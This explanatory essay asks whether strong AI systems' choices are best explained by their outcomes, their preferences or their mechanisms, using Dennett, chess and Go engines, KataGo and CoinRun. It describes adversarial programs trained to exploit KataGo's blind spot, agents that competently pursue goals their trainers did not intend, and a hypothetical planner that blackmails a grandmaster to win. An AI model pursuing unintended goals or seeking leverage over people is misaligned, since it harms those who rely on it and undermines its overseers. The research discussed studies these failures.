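# Explaining a highly capable AI's choices: by their outcomes or by its preferences

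## What it means to explain an AI's choice

An AI system that plays chess, designs an instrument or answers a question picks one option out of many, and people often want to know why. This is harder to explain for a *strong system*, meaning one that makes better choices in the relevant domain than the people judging it, because they cannot check its choices against what they would have done. They may settle for observing that its choices turn out well, credit it with a preference or a goal, or try to trace how it arrived at its answer.

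In a podcast interview (80,000 Hours, 2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described an AI that recommends a way to build a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or they can forbid what they do not understand. If they veto every such proposal, they permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do for them.

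Christiano brought up the accelerator while discussing how to train AI systems, where the same choice arises. A trainer can reward a decision because it had good consequences, without knowing why it had them, or because people understand why the decision is good. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that rewarding consequences alone raises serious safety concerns, and hoped people could gain that understanding through debate. In a debate, a second AI attacks the proposal, the first one answers, and a human who could not have judged the physics directly judges the exchange. Christiano called it an open question whether such debates favour true answers or merely answers that are easy to defend. A judge who needs a second AI to follow the first has not reached an *unaided interpretation*, an understanding people reach without another AI or a trained tool translating for them.

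Physicists have since met a milder version of the case. In 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published new designs for gravitational-wave detectors that they had found using AI. In the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe*, Krenn describes machines that find superhuman solutions, after which "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done". A scientist quoted in the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* recalls that understanding an AI's solutions often took days or weeks, "if we understood them at all". The group therefore trained an AI to write a short computer program for a whole family of experiments, so that physicists can read the program and see which structures recur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes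 Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes designs that improve on human work, though people still do "a lot of baby-sitting". These physicists can study a detector's design without building it, so they can put off deciding whether to approve or forbid it.

### Outcome, preference and mechanism

*Making the “stance” explicit*, an online essay about how people explain AI behaviour, uses an everyday choice as an example, the question of why a friend gets up and fetches a cup of coffee from the next room.

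Suppose a friend gets off the sofa to fetch coffee from next door, and we ask why. One answer is that the friend has a long evening of work ahead and the coffee will keep them awake. This is an *outcome-based explanation*, which accounts for a choice only by the good state it leads to, under a stated standard of good. Here the standard is being awake. Another answer is that the friend wanted coffee and believed there was some next door. This is a *preference attribution*, a claim that the friend favours some outcomes over others, made to explain or predict their actions. A mechanistic explanation would trace the signals from brain to muscle that got the friend off the sofa.

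All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions when circumstances change. If there is a pot of strong tea beside the coffee, someone who knows only that the friend needs to stay awake has no reason to predict one drink over the other. Someone who knows that the friend prefers coffee will predict coffee, and perhaps a walk to the café if the coffee pot is empty. Neither can predict how a sprained ankle would change the friend's plan without knowing how the injury affects walking.

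Explaining the friend's choice by its good outcome requires a standard of what is good, even though the explanation may not mention the friend's wishes. In chess, the rules supply that standard by defining checkmate, so a spectator can explain a strong move by the win it leads to without any opinion on whether the computer cares about winning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argued in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a chess computer's "rationality" amounts to optimal design "relative to a goal" under a set of constraints.

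Suppose nobody knows what the friend is trying to do, and someone explains the trip next door by saying it was good by the friend's own standard. That already attributes a preference to the friend, because people use "preference" to mean a standard of one's own that guides what one does. The two kinds of explanation are therefore more similar than they look, and it matters a good deal whether people know the standard independently of the choices it is supposed to explain.

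The accelerator example falls somewhere between the chess and friend examples. A laboratory can specify its target beam energy and budget and judge the AI's design against them, but two designs may meet those criteria equally well. If the AI regularly picks one kind of design over another in such ties, the criteria don't explain why, and the AI has a *quirk*, which is a specific, stable tendency that its known objective does not predict.

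### Dennett's three stances

Dennett sorted explanations by the strategy of the person making the prediction, using the main example of someone playing against a chess computer. From the *physical stance*, the opponent would trace the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine printed its move. This would work in principle but would be a "pointless and herculean labor". People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged machine will do nothing. From the *design stance*, the opponent assumes that each part works as it should and follows the program through. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the simpler example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without caring whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They would need to consider the physics only if something unusual happened to the clock, such as being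 filled with liquid helium.

The *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone taking this stance works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and expects it to act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett thought that opponents of the best chess computers of 1971 already had little choice but to take this stance. Even the computers' designers could no longer predict their moves by following the program, so a human player did best to look for the most rational move and expect the computer to make it.

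Explanations by mechanism belong to the physical and design stances, which differ in level of detail, and explanations by preference belong to the intentional stance. Outcome-based explanations don't fit neatly into any one stance, because they assume rationality, as the intentional stance does, but can take the goal from a rule book rather than from the AI's preferences.

Dennett acknowledged that intentional predictions are precarious. The predictor may not know what goals or information the system has, several moves may serve the goals equally well, or the predictor may be worse than the machine at finding the best move. The last problem is normal with a strong system. A weaker player can be sure of losing but have little idea how, which writers on AI call Vingean uncertainty.

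The stance can also explain too much. Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. But everyone already knew it would, and the belief and desire were chosen to fit. Dennett's objection provides a good test for attributing a preference to anything, which is whether doing so gives "predictive power" that people did not already have. If everyone already knows that a chess engine was built to win and does win, adding that it *wants* to win fails the test unless some further prediction follows.

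Robert Nozick, another philosopher, challenged Dennett with a case in which a complete account of the mechanism seems to make talk of preferences redundant. He imagined Martians who can predict every particle in a stockbroker's body and so do not need to consider the broker's beliefs and desires. Dennett replied that the Martians would still miss something objective. The broker could order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements or phrases, all with the same effect on the market, and someone who sees only particles does not see what these possibilities have in common. On this view, we are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is a matter of fact. If that is right, a statement about what an AI prefers could be true even if we had a perfect map of its workings.

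### Some terms from machine learning

Most of the AI systems discussed here are *neural networks*, programs made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strength of the connections, applies a simple function and passes the result on. An algorithm adjusts the connection strengths over millions or billions of examples until the network does its task well, as *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains. Engineers do not write the rules the network follows. The *activations* are the lists of numbers that the network computes between its input and its output. They differ from one input to the next, and people who study how a network works internally analyze them.

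In *training by reward*, an evaluator scores what the AI did, and the algorithm changes the AI very slightly so that its actions earn higher scores on average. Then the cycle repeats. *Making the “stance” explicit*, following the researcher Alex Turner, warns that although this training selects behaviour that scores well, it does not directly imply that the resulting system has the score as its goal, or has any goal at all.

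A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers, so that it learns to follow instructions. When other software lets it take a series of actions, people call the result an agent. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict words does nothing except predict words. As in the case of reward, the mistake is to infer a system's goals directly from its training objective, though here people conclude that it has none.

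Many recent models also produce a *chain of thought*, reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. It looks like an explanation in plain English, and sometimes it may be one. But Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which whether the written steps were sound had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and others in which models did better after training on nonsensical steps. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind trust the chain of thought more in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They considered it sound evidence of whether the models of that time were deceiving anyone, but doubted that it would always be enough.

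### "As if" it had a goal, and a goal inside

A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room warm. In this *as-if* sense, a system has a goal when assuming the goal predicts what the system does, and researchers have proposed formal measures of this goal-directedness. In the *represented* sense, something inside the system stands for the goal and steers its behaviour. Dennett treated these as separate empirical claims, since beliefs and desires capture a pattern in what people do whether or not there is a matching pattern in their brains. He also thought there was "no magic moment" at which representation begins. If we gave the thermostat eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its inner states would come to represent the world more richly.

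Behaviour alone can still distinguish between some explanations of what is happening inside an animal or a model. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once outside. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, or it may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned response. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by varying what it reads. The results are harder to interpret, because a model told to deceive may be role-playing, and a prompt meant to make it lie may change what it takes to be true. Smith and colleagues think that claims about a model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, and possibly underdetermined, meaning that no evidence would settle them.

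Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for concluding, from a system's internal activations, that it represents something. First, the activations must carry information about that thing, which researchers check with a *probe*, a small program trained to read the information off the activations. Second, the system must use the information, so that altering it changes the system's behaviour in an intelligible way.

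*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both an agent's behaviour and its internal activations. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to walk to a goal square across a grid with walls, one step at a time and with the whole grid in view. It chose a best possible step 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest, and rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference. A probe recovered a blurred map from the activations that placed the goal, on average, within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were, although some of the agreement between the steps and the map could be luck,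 since the agent had only four moves to choose from.

The evidence that the agent used this map was much weaker. When Arghal and colleagues edited the activations to move the agent or the goal, its choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Editing every layer at the grid description comes close to showing the model a different grid, which would change any agent's route. The information condition looks at least roughly met, but it is still unclear whether the use condition is.

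In the same experiment, the agent also behaved in ways that its goal does not predict. In one layout, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. In another layout, where the key again opened nothing, the agent took it in only 17% of runs, but three quarters of its wrong steps led towards it. An outcome-based explanation cannot explain why the agent favoured one of two equally short routes, while "it is drawn to keys" predicts both that preference and the detours. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, since keys matter in so many games. If so, giving the key a meaningless name should weaken the pull, which we could not predict just from saying that the agent likes keys.

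Even if the agent clearly represented the goal of reaching the square, that goal might not be its own, because the experimenters gave it the instruction. As Millière and Buckner report, Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select actions that help to achieve a goal over several steps. To have desires, the system must also reason with its goals and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built on language models get their goals from designers and do not meet these further conditions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever require much less. They argue that people reliably recognise a model as answering a question, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so the ordinary description already justifies attributing them to the model. Arghal and colleagues state that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

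Three questions can nonetheless be asked of a game-playing program, a chatbot or a machine-made proof, whatever one thinks about minds:

1. How much can people predict from the outcome alone, using a standard of good that they know independently of the system's choices?
2. What does an attributed preference, goal or quirk add, in predictions that later behaviour could prove wrong?
3. How much of the reasoning behind the choice could people understand unaided, and where did they need another machine to translate it?

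## Chess and Go engines: predicting the win without predicting the move

Outcome-based explanations work best in board games, where the rules define a win and programs have outplayed people for years. *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess, records that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997. Anyone who could have predicted all of Deep Blue's moves could have played as well as it did. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, extends this to any game too complicated for perfect play, where weaker players cannot predict a stronger player's exact moves.

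Vingean uncertainty grows as a chess program gets stronger, because people become surer that it will win and less sure how. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the more recent example of Stockfish 17. People who play this chess program can't predict its moves, but almost anyone can predict that it will win.

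A chess player can confidently expect to lose to Deep Blue without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves determine the result. A thought experiment shows how this is possible. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the player writes down how likely each legal move seems. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The player has the same expectations about either program's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move the player rated at 1% is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the player has probably overlooked something. A player can know the rules of chess without knowing all their consequences, and a strong program's surprising move is evidence about those consequences.

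Yudkowsky made an earlier version of the point in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), where he asked what it means for him to believe that Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". To predict either player's move, Yudkowsky could only choose the best move he could find himself, so he would make the same prediction for both. Believing that Kasparov is better helps him predict only how the game will end.

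### Putting a number on the result

Chess players measure differences in strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, then, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, *d* is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so over a hundred games the weaker player can expect about one point, from one win or two draws. The formula doesn't use the position on the board. Someone who has never played chess can therefore use it to predict the result, even though the weaker player cannot predict the stronger player's next move while looking at the board.

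How confidently we can predict a machine's win depends on how much stronger it is than its opponent. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, which corresponds to a rating advantage of only about 60 Elo points. Six games are far too few for a good estimate, but Kasparov clearly had much less reason than a club player to feel sure of losing.

A rating also leaves out a lot of detail. The blogger apriiori, in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), quotes a short story in which a character describes a rating gap as many small differences in skill that mostly favor the same player. A difference counts for more if it affects positions that are likely to come up when the two people play. A player who is hopeless in one rare kind of position can therefore keep a very high rating, as long as opponents don't know how to reach that position.

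### How a Go program chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. KataGo, a free program that volunteers help to train, works in much the same way, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations:

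1. The network takes in the position and produces two outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, as a first guess at which moves deserve attention. The *value* estimates the chance of winning from that position.
2. The search follows one possible line of play. At each step it takes the move with the highest total of two numbers, which are the average value of the positions it has led to so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that the policy favours and shrinks each time the search tries the move.
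3. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there.
4. The program repeats this for a set number of *visits*, which can range from a handful to millions, and then normally plays the move that it has visited most.

Suppose the policy gives move A 60% and move B 5%, and A at first appears to have a 55% chance of winning. The search mostly visits A early on. Then it finds a strong reply to A and follows it more and more often, and A's average falls to 40%. B's bonus has hardly shrunk, so the search tries B, finds positions with about a 52% chance of winning, and keeps returning to them. The program plays B, even though the policy strongly favoured A.

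KataGo learns by playing against itself. After each game, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to match the moves the search favoured, and the value to predict who won. Better predictions improve the search, which then produces better training examples. Deep Blue also combined search with evaluation, but its engineers wrote the evaluation by hand.

When we explain a move by the win it leads to, we are therefore relying on more than a record of victories, because the developers built winning into the value estimate. But "it plays what wins" is still shorthand, since KataGo plays the move that its search rates most highly, and the search depends on estimates learned almost entirely from games against itself.

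### When the outcome is enough

Yudkowsky's main example in *Belief in Intelligence* is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict a single turn but is sure where the car will end up. He notes that this confidence requires knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get him there, and knows the city well enough.

The same conditions apply to a game program. People need to know its objective independently of the moves they want to explain, and they need evidence that it is good at achieving that objective. The position also has to be of a kind the program has shown it can play well, just as the friend's skill at getting around one city is little help in another.

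Readers of the essay disagreed about whether this kind of prediction is special. One said we can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom even if we can't calculate its path, and asked whether that made gravity intelligent too. Another answered that we can work out where the ball will end up from the chance of it going left or right at each bumper. The case of RandomBlue shows that we can't work out that Kasparov will win just from the chance of each of his moves. We also need to know what he is trying to do. A third reader saw no mystery. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature without predicting when the heating will come on, because the thermostat switches the heating on and off to produce that temperature. If that is right, outcome-based explanation requires only a process that adjusts its actions until it gets a particular result, and the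 process need not be intelligent.

A reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's Principle objected that a patient person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. This is possible in theory, but the principle concerns people without machine aid, and the calculation would take them too long to be feasible. It would also be an explanation from Dennett's design stance. Someone who finished it would know the next move but might still not know why it was good.

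The condition about range is easy to overlook. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the deciding game, few people in the Go world had expected this, and KataGo had easily beaten professionals who had the same handicap. But Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report on the second game, adds that KataGo could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin kept the position simple and protected the lead of about 17 points the handicap gave him. KataGo's earlier results were good evidence of how it would do against most professionals, but weaker evidence of how it would do against the best of them with hours to think.

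### From the board to the world

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to AI systems that act in the real world. The smarter such systems are, they argue, the harder it is to predict exactly what they will do, and the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This difference in predictability should be larger in more complicated environments. In noughts and crosses, people can play perfectly themselves, so a superhuman player has no moves that would surprise them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* contrasts this with showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century, who would not recognise it as a way to cool a house because they would not know the physics behind it.

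The same entry warns against treating unpredictability as a sign of strength. A program may surprise people just because it searches options they find hard to think about, and still be worse than they are at the task.

The prediction is also harder to use in the real world. Chess players know Stockfish's goal. For an AI with a broader job, people may have to infer the goal from its behaviour, and several goals may fit. Stockfish also has a record of many games, whereas an AI may redesign a power grid only once. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim applies only if the system has a goal and is good at achieving it, and people will often be unsure of both.

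People disagree about whether every strong planner fits this description. One example from online discussions of AI risk is an AI asked for a plan to beat a grandmaster. Some of the plans most likely to work have little to do with chess, such as asking about a certain trip to Madrid so that the grandmaster realises the opponent knows about an affair and quietly loses. One side concludes that a powerful search for plans will tend to find ones that acquire leverage and resources far beyond the task. The other side answers that chess engines already beat grandmasters by searching only legal moves. A planner with more options might win more reliably, but the task does not require one, so selecting programs for strong chess need not produce such a planner.

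KataGo gives a further reason for doubt, because it can play with the search switched off, picking each move from the policy alone without working through any continuation. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest network of 2022 played about as well as a top-100 European player in this mode. We can still predict that it will beat most people, and "it leads to a win" is still a fair account of most of its moves. But it doesn't compare future outcomes when it chooses them. The search did that during training, and the policy learned to imitate the results. A strong system can therefore behave as if it were planning without planning at the time.

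### Several moves that win

When several moves win, the outcome doesn't explain why the program chose one over the others, just as it didn't explain the choice among equally good accelerator designs. People are then tempted to explain the choice by attributing a taste or temperament to the program.

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The headline of VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) attributes the narrow win to caution. At the press conference, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis said instead that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning", not the size of the margin.

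If one move wins by 20 points in 97 out of 100 continuations and another wins by half a point in 99, a program that maximises its chance of winning plays the second. Its objective, which values a half-point win as much as a 20-point win, explains this apparent caution. Once all reasonable moves are certain to win, they score the same under that objective. In his video commentaries on AlphaGo's games against itself, the professional Go player Michael Redmond often found that the winning side let a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point in the last 20 moves or so. These moves gave up points without making the win any safer, so they show indifference to the margin rather than caution.

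The two accounts also differ about what happens when the program is losing. A cautious player would keep the loss small, but a program that maximizes only its chance of winning has no reason to, since losing by 50 points is no worse than losing by one. AlphaGo's play deteriorated after it fell behind in the fourth game of its match with Lee Sedol. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) describes it making threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost it points. These moves count against caution as an explanation, but the objective doesn't fully explain them either. Kierulf notes that such threats can also reduce later opportunities, which a program trying to win should preserve.

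DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes the program's "style" and says that in one complicated opening, the Magic Sword, it "often prefers" to take secure territory and let the opponent build a strong wall facing the centre. The same article shows a game in which AlphaGo let White take three corners while its own stones exerted influence across the whole board. In another game, it played six stones along the second line from the edge, which most players would consider shameful, for only 4 points of territory. Neither a general preference for territory nor one for influence predicts both games. It is more accurate to say that AlphaGo chose territory or influence according to which its evaluation rated higher in that position.

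The narrower statement about the Magic Sword may still be useful, because an opponent can use it to predict play in a particular opening, which the objective of winning doesn't allow. Whether the choice is a quirk depends on how good the alternatives are. If AlphaGo's line is stronger, the objective explains the choice, and professionals can learn from it. The Korean professional Kim Jiseok played the same line in a tournament and won. If the usual line is just as good, AlphaGo's regular choice needs another explanation, perhaps the policy's first guesses, which affect how the search distributes its visits.

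### The encirclement weakness

Wang and colleagues looked for positions where KataGo does not play a winning move. They could run its network on any position, but did not look at the strengths of its connections. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own turns. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers began with older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as the adversary improved.

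A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

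They then trained a new adversary against this patched version. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. Against the patched KataGo without search, it won all 1,048 games. Against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which is already much stronger than any human, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

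The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo implies, by the Elo formula, that it is about 620 points stronger. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary easily, and KataGo beats human amateurs, so no set of ratings can rank all three correctly. KataGo's developers use a variety of networks in their rating games to avoid this rock-paper-scissors problem, but they are all KataGo networks, and none is trained to find this weakness.

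A person can also use the strategy, though it took a machine to discover it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied records of the adversary's games and learned the method well enough to play it without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way.

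Anyone relying on "it plays what wins" would have expected KataGo to win these games. KataGo's own value estimate typically gave it more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Someone who knew that KataGo misjudges large rings of its own stones would have predicted the loss, roughly where on the board it would happen, and KataGo's failure to defend the ring while there was still time to save it. The weakness is therefore a quirk, and attributing it to KataGo passes the test that Dennett's lectern failed.

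### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the encirclement had already begun. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of network. KataGo then used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, and its developer suspected that this led it to judge whether a group was safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues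 therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Each defence failed against a newly trained version of the encirclement:

| Program | Defence | Attack's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 65% | 4,096 |
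| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on further attacks as well | 56% | 65,536 |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds against new adversaries | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program | Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. The December 2023 network lost only 27% of games when it had 65,536 visits per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. After the nine rounds of training, another new adversary won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Human players find the different rings about equally easy to deal with. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had encountered, but this carried over poorly to the next variation.

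The developers were still working on the problem in 2025. When they posted an additional network that April, they warned on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page that it might fall behind on fixes for blind spots and misjudged positions, since training on these was continuing. In August 2026 they began switching KataGo's self-play to transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a transformer does not remove the weakness by itself. But their transformer was weaker than the standard KataGo for the same amount of search, and they did not rule out that a much deeper one would do better.

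### A preference or a gap in competence

One could object that KataGo lost because it misjudged the position, not because of what it prefers. Its moves made sense given its value estimate of 99%. In Dennett's terms, we can still attribute to it the desire to win and add a false belief that its ring is safe. The outcome-based explanation then holds in a weaker form, that KataGo plays what it evaluates as winning.

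The evidence mostly supports this reply. If KataGo preferred to lose rings, more search should make little difference, because it would only make the loss clearer. But as KataGo searched more, it judged the decisive positions more accurately and the adversary won less often. Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then cannot legally recapture one. If KataGo were generous, we would expect gifts in other positions too, but the adversary has to set up a very particular situation to get one.

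But a quirk doesn't have to be a preference. An opponent who knows about the rings can win without deciding whether the cause is a strange desire or a false belief. The distinction matters more to the developers. If KataGo misjudges rings, they need to improve its evaluation, but a better evaluation would help a program with some other goal pursue that goal more effectively.

"A gap in competence" could also mean several different faults. Tseng and colleagues think that KataGo's network fails to represent the ring as a feature at all, although human amateurs learn it easily. In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack, one writer hoped that KataGo almost has the right concept, with one or two bugs that more training could remove. The writer worried that it might instead make a huge number of small misjudgements, so that someone could always train a new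 adversary to exploit another one. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* thought the newer attacks looked more like a problem of foresight, because they keep the disaster too many moves away for the network to detect.

New adversaries keep succeeding, which suggests that the weakness is not just one or two bugs. But they are also getting harder to produce, so much more training might eventually work. Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo's network by comparing its activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in it. The activations stayed similar through the 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few places in the 26th. Training against the attack changed the activations in much the same places. These results narrow down where the network handles rings, but do not yet explain how it arrives at 99% confidence in a group that it is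 about to lose.

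## The coin-collecting agent: two goals that fit the same behaviour

KataGo lost to the encirclement while still playing to win, because it misjudged whether its stones were safe. An AI can also fail by keeping its skill but using it for something its trainers never intended. Researchers first demonstrated this in a video game simple enough for anyone to follow. Even in that game, it was hard to tell what goal the agent was pursuing.

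### Moving the coin

The game is CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well AI agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with monsters and other deadly obstacles in between. Collecting the coin is the only way to earn a reward. A program generates the levels, so there are always new ones to test an agent on.

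In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play a video game from the pixels on the screen. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin would have earned the same reward as one whose goal was to reach the right-hand end. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place within reach. It generally ran past the coin to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

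Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, a name Rohin Shah proposed. In a new situation, the agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its trainers intended. If the agent dies or gets stuck, they call it a capability failure. They argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad results, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

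Until the coin was moved, people could explain each of the agent's runs to the right by its good outcome, because each run ended at the coin. They knew what counted as good without inferring it from the agent's behaviour, because they had chosen the reward themselves. But that explanation predicts that the agent will stop for a coin halfway along the level. The agent usually ran past it, as we would expect if it just heads right.

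An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That rate alone is consistent with an agent that seeks the coin but often fails to reach it. However, a script that only moved right, with or without jumping, got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. One level was more revealing, because the agent jumped up and down at the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

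### Several wrong goals

Ruling out the coin left other goals that fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent had always ended its training levels beside a wall, so it might have learned to seek the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

Their training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward is still to come. The researchers examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, and the actor then left that spot.

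The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find an AI's goal by looking inside it. They would naturally inspect the critic, which estimates how good a situation is, and would wrongly predict that the agent would stay at the wall.

### How training shapes the goal

The same thing happened in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They rewarded another agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this is a mistake only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines.

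In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key helped it earn more reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

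Such leanings can be surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Some learned to find one object, and others learned to find two, one after the other. Brown and Young then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

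Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, treating the objects as players and each choice as a game. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs. Training had not required the agents to be consistent in this way. Attributing preferences to these agents lets people predict a good deal more than they could from the reward alone.

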